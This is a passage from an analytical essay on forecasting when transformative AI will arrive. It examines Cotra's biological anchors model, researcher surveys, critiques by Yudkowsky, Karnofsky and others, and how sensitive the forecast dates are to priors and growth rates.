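Failure through six orders of magnitude raises it to 10/70, or 14%, and failure through twelve raises it to 10/40, or 25%. The table adds forecasters who start at 25% and 50%:

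| Orders of magnitude that have failed | "Never", starting at 10% | Starting at 25% | Starting at 50% | Next order of magnitude is enough, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 6 | 14% | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| 12 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 17 | 67% | 86% | 95% | 33% |

The forecaster who starts with a 10% probability of "never" always considers it twice as likely as success at the next order of magnitude of compute. Failure rules out only the levels that developers have tried, and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion. A failure can therefore raise both the probability that the next training run will succeed and the probability that none ever will.

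The central estimate for late 2026 is that developers have covered about seven of the 18 orders of magnitude. If all seven count as failures to reach human-level AI, the probability that no amount of compute is enough has risen from 10% to 15%. Under Cotra's mixture it has risen only to about 12%, because she gave those low levels less probability.

These failures don't help a forecaster decide whether the compute requirement lies above the range or the methods fail at any scale, since TAI would not exist yet in either case. They also provide no evidence about how much compute anyone will be able to afford.

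### Why partial successes count against "never"

The only fact the calculation uses about each training run is that it didn't produce human-level AI. But if AI systems gain abilities as compute grows, that is evidence against the hypothesis that no amount of compute is enough, because a method that will eventually work should usually improve along the way, while one that can't work is more likely to stall.

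After seven failures, the odds that no amount of compute is enough are 10 to 55, a probability of 15%. If the progress observed since 2020 was twice as likely in a world where some amount is enough as in one where no amount is, the odds become 10 to 110 and the probability drops to 8%. If the progress was only 1.6 times as likely, it would still cancel the effect of all seven failures. After twelve failures, it would have to be three times as likely to cancel their effect.

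The right ratio depends on what the sceptic expected. Progress in language and mathematics is strong evidence against the view that neural networks would never manage either, but weak evidence against the view that they would manage both and still lack a particular ability.

Learning new skills quickly is one such ability. In 2020 Cotra wrote that AI models had not clearly shown this ability, and suggested that they might just be too small. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still listed learning from a few examples among the gaps between AI and AGI, according to Fortune (2026). He also listed continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning, and thought AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". The persistence of this gap is weak evidence that no amount of compute is enough, because Cotra put most of her probability on requirements above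 the compute available in early 2026.

Davidson's prior ignores partial progress, and he says his approach becomes less useful when forecasters can measure how close a technology is to a goal, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. There is no agreed measure of progress toward AGI.

### What researchers think about scaling

The best-known survey on this question is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America.

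The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI (systems that act in the physical world), and AAAI warns that these respondents selected themselves. If the same share answered the questions on AGI, the result comes from about 150 people.

The survey's 76% and Cotra's 10% describe different things. Cotra's figure allows for training runs of 10⁴¹ FLOP and beyond, whereas survey respondents probably imagined runs that a company might pay for. Her mixture gives only a 23% chance that 10³¹ FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. A researcher who agreed with her completely, and took the question to be about runs of that size, could also have answered "unlikely".

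Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes a newer survey. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026 about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Their answers were:

- 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.
- 26.2% said current methods might be enough.
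- 19.4% said current methods are enough.
- 3.9%, in answer to a separate question about dates, said AGI cannot be achieved.

Asked when AGI would arrive, 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. Together these groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 18% must believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it will exist within five years. Cotra's assumption that TAI won't arrive this century if the methods of 2020 fail would badly misrepresent these researchers' views.

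The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the fall from 76% to 52% doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. It also says that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI.

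### The arguments about a ceiling

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the most prominent sceptic. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Some of the sceptics it describes think the structure of these models prevents them from representing the world as people do, and others blame the way developers train them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field has moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research, "just with big computers".

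The AAAI chapter on embodied AI gives one way such a claim could be true. It argues that a system that only reads text or watches video can't learn how to act, because it never tries an action and sees the result. More text wouldn't solve this, however large the network. But Cotra's definition of required compute assumes that developers have suitable training environments, which could include simulated worlds and robots. LeCun could therefore be right about language models even if the compute requirement, as Cotra defines it, is finite. The chapter also identifies no intrinsic obstacle so far to human-level embodied systems.

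Other critics point to diminishing returns. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems built from cooperating AI agents, accepts that scaling works but says each further step brings a smaller improvement. On its own, this is a reason to expect a high compute requirement rather than an infinite one. Under DeepMind's scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining excess loss, both at 10²⁵ FLOP and at 10³⁵ FLOP. A distribution over orders of magnitude already allows for this pattern.

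Gary Marcus has a better argument for a ceiling. R&D World reports his view that scaling laws are only empirical observations, like Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip, and that the trend has begun to fade. A law that fits existing training runs may well fail for runs that use several orders of magnitude more compute. Scaling laws also predict how well a model guesses the next word, and nobody has shown that doing this accurately enough amounts to general intelligence.

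The progress made since these warnings began is the evidence against a nearby ceiling. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected slower progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This record is a reason to doubt claims that progress is about to stop, but it cannot show whether progress would continue for another ten orders of magnitude of compute.

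A lack of funding could also limit progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that, according to a long-running Stanford study, scaling is hitting limits and AI is "not yet paying its way". If investors stopped funding larger training runs because the returns were too low, progress might stall even though more compute would have worked. Observers could easily mistake the stall for a failure of the methods.

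### The changing meaning of "current methods"

What people call current methods has changed a great deal since 2020. Most of the compute for GPT-3 went into predicting text. Todd lists four sources of recent progress: this initial training, reinforcement learning, extra computation while the model answers, and software that lets a model work as an agent. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train reasoning models, rewards a model's successful attempts.

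Some of this was already available in 2020. AlphaStar learned largely by reinforcement learning, and Cotra described how developers might automate customer service by training a language model on transcripts and then rewarding the answers that people rated highly. Her definition also allows two to five years of engineering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, so forecasters could disagree about whether it was a product of 2020 methods or a new algorithm.

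The first forecaster treats the success of reasoning models as evidence that 2020 methods work at some scale. The second learns little about 2020 methods from it, and could still believe that they would have failed with any amount of compute. The second forecaster might still expect TAI soon, because the newer methods could succeed.

Surveys have the same ambiguity. *Position* presents agents as an alternative to scaling a single model, while Todd calls them "the next stage of scaling". If somebody builds AGI by giving a much larger language model good agent software, both views could be considered right. A respondent who told AAAI that scaling current approaches was unlikely to work could be right or wrong, depending on what they had meant by "current".

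A forecaster in 2026 therefore needs separate estimates of the chance that today's methods fail at every scale and the chance that nobody finds better ones in time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that today's methods fail and, if they do, a 50% chance that researchers develop sufficient new ones by 2060. There is then a 20% chance that today's methods fail and TAI does not arrive by 2060. Cotra's assumption would count the whole 40% as no TAI this century.

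## Tests of whether the priors or the evidence decide the forecast

Forecasters choose many of the numbers in these models by judgement, including the probability that no amount of compute is enough. Some critics believe these choices decide the whole forecast, and that the neuroscience, scaling laws and simulations add little. One way to check is to change a single part of a model and see how far the dates move.

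### The charge that the anchors carry no information

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the date of AGI depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters can extrapolate the first from graphs, but can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third, so they cannot calculate a date.

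Yudkowsky's main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and strong AI to arrive at about the same time. Yudkowsky says the hardware forecast was almost exactly right, but the AI did not appear. Later forecasters used the computation in all of evolution instead of the speed of one brain, and Cotra then used the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. Yudkowsky thinks they all repeated Moravec's mistake.

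Yudkowsky explains the mistake with an analogy to energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains clearly use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details. He therefore rejects the brain-based estimate both as an anchor and as the median of a wide distribution. He also argues that combining several estimates doesn't help if all of them measure the wrong thing.

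The analogy combines two questions, whether compute is the right scale and whether forecasters can use the brain to locate human-level AI on that scale. A commenter on the dialogue addressed the first, replying that compute for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so growth in compute probably explains more of the progress. Scaling laws also relate a network's performance to its training compute, and no similar law exists for watts. But a forecaster could accept all of this and still have no reason to think that a network needs roughly as much computation as a brain, so these points don't answer Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors on the second question.

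Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods and 50 times more compute should have been able to match any deep-learning system of 2021. Yudkowsky finds this absurd, because networks with many layers barely worked in 2006. Cotra distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, and based her halving time on studies of steady improvements. This answers part of the objection, but a single rate of progress still cannot represent a change like the one after 2006.

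Yudkowsky raised a difficulty with his own argument through the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy. He had said both that Cotra's estimate was uninformative and that it was predictably too high. If it is too high, we can infer from it that less compute would be enough, so it is informative. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this and separated the two claims. He now said that we can learn very little from the biological estimate, and that his own view of AI, which doesn't use it, implies earlier dates.

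*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes his preference for dates before 2050 as basically correct in hindsight, although the new paradigm he expected has not appeared. It attributes Cotra's late date mainly to her assumption of slow growth, which is unrelated to the brain. Her dates could therefore be too late even if her estimate of required compute is good, and nobody yet knows whether it is.

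Elsewhere in the dialogue, a character named Humbali insists that Yudkowsky should allow for being wrong by spreading his probability more widely, which would make his median later. Yudkowsky replies that a distribution with a median 50,000 years away would be wider still, but would imply about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali concedes is overconfident. General doubt about a forecast is not a reason to move it earlier or later, so it cannot justify one particular broad distribution.

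### Whether the model can set bounds

Holden Karnofsky, who was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepts many of the criticisms of Cotra's model. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees that the calculation treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous training run, and thinks it will almost certainly come about in another way. He contrasts the model with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's leaves out influences that are sure to matter, such as the difficulty of finding training data. He uses it to decide which probabilities would be surprising:

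| TAI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

He reasons that by 2060 developers will be able to afford nearly the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, and will have had 40 years to solve other problems. He would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by then. He normally translates that phrase into a probability of 60% to 65%, but lowers it to 50% here because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

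In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky objects that Yudkowsky gives the impression that the model assumes TAI will come from present-day machine learning. An upper bound on the date doesn't need that assumption, since a method that needs less compute would only bring the date forward. He also says that the model gives people who expect TAI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

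This is a good answer to the complaint that AI won't be built by brute force, but a weaker one to the doubt that brute force would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT's design would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, however large the network. If so, we could not infer when TAI must arrive from the cost of scaling that design up to the size of a brain. Larger models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which counts against an early ceiling, though developers also changed how they train them.

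The model's own results show which bounds it supports. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the figures Cotra obtained with conservative and aggressive settings:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The probability varies by a factor of 1.5 for 2100 and by a factor of more than 20 for 2036. All three figures for 2100 lie within Karnofsky's range. For 2036, the conservative figure is far below his minimum of 10%, which means his minimum depends on rejecting the conservative settings. According to Karnofsky's earlier summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra herself thought the model was probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about the period beyond fifty years.

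Even the figures for 2100 depend on the 10% probability Cotra gives to compute requirements above all six of her hypotheses. Someone who gave 50% to "never" could not put the probability of TAI by 2100 above 50%, however much budgets grew or hardware improved.

### Removing all the anchors but one

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argues that the disputed anchors hardly matter. If a forecaster keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, he writes, "the model's estimates barely change". He gives no calculation, but the claim can be tested with the earlier reconstruction of Cotra's mixture, which uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude for each hypothesis. In every row below, 10% of the probability stays on "none of the six", and the remaining hypotheses share the other 90% in their original proportions.

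| Hypotheses kept | 10% chance of being enough | 50% chance of being enough | Chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 18% |
| Medium horizon only | 4 × 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ | 12% |
| All but lifetime and short horizon | 2 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³⁶ | 9% |
| All but long horizon and evolution | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10³³ | 24% |

Alexander is right about the median, which moves by less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. But without the low-compute hypotheses, the amount of compute with a 10% chance of being enough rises by about 1.6 orders of magnitude, equal to nearly three years of the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra expected.

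The last two rows show why the median hardly moves in the second row. Removing the two hypotheses that require the least compute raises the median by 1.5 orders of magnitude, and removing the two that require the most lowers it by 1.7, so the effects nearly cancel when all four are removed. The median would hardly move if these outer anchors were worthless, or if they were excellent and happened to lie at equal distances on either side, so the test is little help in judging their quality.

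Removing anchors also does not test the estimate of the brain's computation that all six hypotheses share, so it cannot answer Yudkowsky, who objects mainly to that estimate.

Cotra's own medians contradict Alexander's further claim that, over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude, the choice of horizon makes little difference compared with the rate of algorithmic progress. The short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP is seven orders of magnitude above the starting point of 10²⁴, and the long-horizon median of 10³⁸ is fourteen above it, so choosing the long horizon doubles the waiting time at any steady pace. The error in Cotra's growth rate, which Alexander considers decisive, had about the same effect.

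### Replacing the growth rates

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model's output can depend mainly on one or two assumed inputs. He mainly criticized the assumption that computers will keep getting cheaper. If they do, he reasoned, developers will eventually be able to afford almost any training method, even a simulation of evolution. To test this, he removed hardware progress from the model, and the probability of TAI by 2100 fell from 78% to 34%, a drop that Paul Christiano later explained.

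The fall shows that hardware matters a great deal, but it comes from removing about seven orders of magnitude of growth from a model that assigns each one a probability of around 6%. Removing the same amount of growth in spending or algorithms would have had a similar effect. The result depends on both the width of the requirement distribution and the total growth in compute, of which hardware is the largest part.

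Nostalgebraist added in passing that Cotra's estimate of future algorithmic progress deserved even less trust, and it turned out to be her largest error. Alexander notes that correcting it alone would have brought her overall forecast very close to current expectations.

Hadshar ran a more systematic experiment in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, keeping Cotra's distribution for required compute but replacing the growth rates. The new rates came from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament that also supplied inputs for Epoch AI's model. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each of the main questions.

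| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute halves in | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles in | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the compute needed in | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |

With these inputs, Cotra's model gave much later dates. The aggressive and conservative rows use the ends of a 90% interval for the superforecasters' median answers.

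| Growth inputs | TAI by 2030 | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Hadshar found that slower growth in spending delayed the median most, followed by the slower fall in prices. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress offsets much of this at first. Their three rates add up to about 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, and Cotra's to between 0.33 and 0.39. However, their starting point is about 150 times lower, because they expected a much cheaper training run and less compute per dollar. If both sets of rates continued unchanged, the median would move only to about the early 2060s. The rest of the delay to 2090 probably comes from the limits in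 Cotra's model, which make growth level off, so each order of magnitude of the shortfall takes longer to make up.

Some of the differences arise because the superforecasters and Cotra answered different questions. The superforecasters predicted retail prices for chips, while Cotra allowed for the lower prices that large companies pay. They also estimated algorithmic progress on ImageNet, whereas she estimated it for a transformative model.

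The experiment shows that a forecaster can leave the distribution for required compute unchanged and still move the median date by 40 years. It doesn't show that 2090 is a better forecast. By 2023, the largest training run had cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, and the price of compute was below the range of their forecasts. Using the growth rates measured since then moves the date earlier instead, as in Crox's re-run.

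The test held the distribution over required compute fixed, so it does not show how much that distribution matters. Hadshar warns that the model is very sensitive to it, and that with a low enough requirement, even the superforecasters' growth rates would be consistent with TAI arriving very soon.

### Swapping one prior for another

The opposite test keeps the growth in compute fixed and changes the prior. Suppose developers start at 10²⁴ FLOP, and one forecaster uses a log-uniform distribution from that point to 10⁴¹ FLOP, the range between Cotra's lifetime and evolution figures. Because this range covers 17 orders of magnitude, the chance of success reaches 10% after compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude and 50% after it grows by 8.5.

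Another forecaster uses a bell curve centred on 10³⁵ FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The median is 11 orders of magnitude away. On a bell curve, 10% of the probability lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the centre, so the chance of success reaches 10% after

11 − 1.28 × 3 ≈ 7.2 orders of magnitude.

The next table converts these distances into years using the two growth rates from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which are the 0.56 orders of magnitude a year that Cotra and Davidson expected and the 1.03 that Epoch AI's data imply.

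| Prior | Growth per year | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0.56 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Bell curve | 0.56 | 13 | 20 |
| Log-uniform | 1.03 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Bell curve | 1.03 | 7.0 | 11 |

Replacing the log-uniform prior with the bell curve multiplies the time to a 10% chance of TAI by about four, but lengthens the time to the median by less than a third. The faster growth rate cuts both times by nearly half. The growth rate therefore matters most for estimating when TAI becomes more likely than not, while the prior matters more for deciding whether to prepare for TAI arriving within the next few years.

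Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* gives Cotra's published dates as 2031 for a 10% chance and 2052 for a 50% chance, which are 11 and 32 years after 2020. Her median is later than any in the table, partly because growth slows in her model.

These two priors differ in more than shape, since the bell curve is also narrower and has a higher centre. A fairer test of shape gives the bell curve the same centre (10³²·⁵ FLOP) and standard deviation (4.9 orders of magnitude) as the log-uniform prior, and removes the part below 10²⁴ FLOP. This adjusted curve reaches 10% after 3.1 orders of magnitude and 50% after 8.8. Shape alone therefore accounts for 1.4 of the 5.5 orders of magnitude between the original priors' 10% levels. The rest comes from the centre and width the forecaster chooses.

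### Robustness within one family

Each forecaster could test their own prior and conclude that the exact inputs hardly matter. The log-uniform forecaster might move the upper endpoint from 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ FLOP, and the other might vary the standard deviation from 2.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude:

| Prior | Change | Orders of magnitude to 10% | Orders of magnitude to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | Upper endpoint from 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ FLOP | 1.5 to 1.9 | 7.5 to 9.5 |
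| Bell curve | Standard deviation from 2.5 to 3.5 | 7.8 to 6.5 | 11 |

Both would report that the 10% level is stable to within about one order of magnitude, but the two ranges are more than four orders of magnitude apart. A narrow range of results shows that the inputs within a family make little difference, but it is not a reason to choose that family. The same applies to Davidson's conclusion that his inputs matter more than the form of his distribution, which held for calendar years but not for compute.

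Trying many distribution families can also make a forecaster too confident in the result. Three distributions fitted to the same median and upper limit will match on both because the forecaster fixed those values. They can differ only in the probabilities that the fit left open, which are often the early ones.

### Making growth uncertain

Hobbhahn objected that Cotra's fixed growth rates made the output too narrow. Because the rates were fixed, a single run of the model also couldn't show how much of the spread in dates came from growth. Alexander suggested that a formal analysis with distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input.

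Suppose that annual growth in effective compute is equally likely to be 0.30, 0.56 or 1.03 orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' rates imply the lowest of these. With the bell-curve prior from the swap test, the chance of success within ten years is 0.4%, 4% or 41% respectively, for an average of 15%.

| Prior | Growth per year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
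| Bell curve | Fixed at 0.56 | 4% | 53% | 97% |
| Bell curve | Uncertain | 15% | 52% | 74% |
| Log-uniform | Fixed at 0.56 | 33% | 66% | 99% |
| Log-uniform | Uncertain | 37% | 67% | 84% |

Replacing fixed growth with uncertain growth quadruples the bell-curve forecaster's probability of TAI in the first ten years but barely moves the median. It also raises the probability that TAI takes more than 30 years from 3% to about 25%. The log-uniform forecaster's early probability hardly changes, because each order of magnitude adds the same probability anywhere in the range, so only the average growth rate matters until the fastest case reaches the upper endpoint. The ratio of the log-uniform forecaster's early probability to the bell-curve forecaster's therefore falls from about nine to one to about two and a half to one.

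*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* recommends moderate uncertainty about each of several parameters, which would make the final distribution much wider than the report's, which has a median of about 2052. The model might then do little to narrow anyone's uncertainty about dates. The comment acknowledges that Cotra ran a sensitivity analysis and never claimed that the model included every consideration.

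Adding distributions helps only if their centres are about right, and Davidson's were not. Hobbhahn later judged that his own forecast was also too late. In a December 2023 update to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he gave a median of 2030 or earlier, which was earlier than even the aggressive scenario in his original post. He also wrote that he had not selected only the disagreements that led to earlier dates, so the post was at least an attempt to test the model in both directions.

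### What the absence of TAI says about the priors

If evidence decides the forecast, forecasters should eventually be able to use it to choose which prior to drop. The central estimate is that developers had reached 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms by late 2026. The log-uniform prior in the swap test gave a 35% chance that this much compute would be enough for human-level AI, and the bell curve gave 5%. If all that compute counts as having failed, the log-uniform prior gave that outcome a 65% chance and the bell curve gave it 95%. This favors the bell curve by about 1.5 to 1, so a forecaster who began with equal confidence in both priors would now give the bell curve 60%.

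More failures wouldn't do much to distinguish the two priors. The ratio peaks at about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the bell curve, when runs reach between 10³² and 10³³ FLOP, and then falls as less of the bell curve's probability remains at higher levels of compute. At 10³⁸ FLOP it would slightly favour the log-uniform prior.

The arrival of TAI would not settle which prior was better either. The log-uniform prior gives a 5.9% probability to TAI arriving between 10³⁰ and 10³¹ FLOP, and the bell curve gives 4.3%. An arrival between 10³⁵ and 10³⁶ FLOP would favour the bell curve by only 2.2 to 1. One outcome cannot do much to confirm or refute a broad distribution, because such a distribution makes no outcome very surprising.

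The failures have nevertheless changed what depends on the choice. If both forecasters remove everything below 10³⁰ FLOP and start again from there, at 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, their dates are much closer:

| Prior, after removing levels below 10³⁰ FLOP | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Bell curve centred on 10³⁵ FLOP | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Bell curve centred on 10³⁸ FLOP | 4.1 | 7.8 |

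The fourfold difference in the 10% date between the first two priors has shrunk to about eight months, and the log-uniform prior now has the later median. The third prior, centred on Cotra's long-horizon median, still gives a 10% date three years later than the log-uniform one. The failures barely change this third prior, because it had at most 0.4% of its probability on those levels of compute.

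Evidence for choosing between forecasters' central estimates would have to come from systems that fall short of transformative AI (TAI). For instance, if long-horizon training is necessary, models trained on short tasks should keep failing at months-long projects, however much compute developers add. Each forecaster could predict how much training compute a model will need to complete such projects. This would test the reasoning behind their central estimate long before anyone trains a model with the amount of compute they estimate for TAI.
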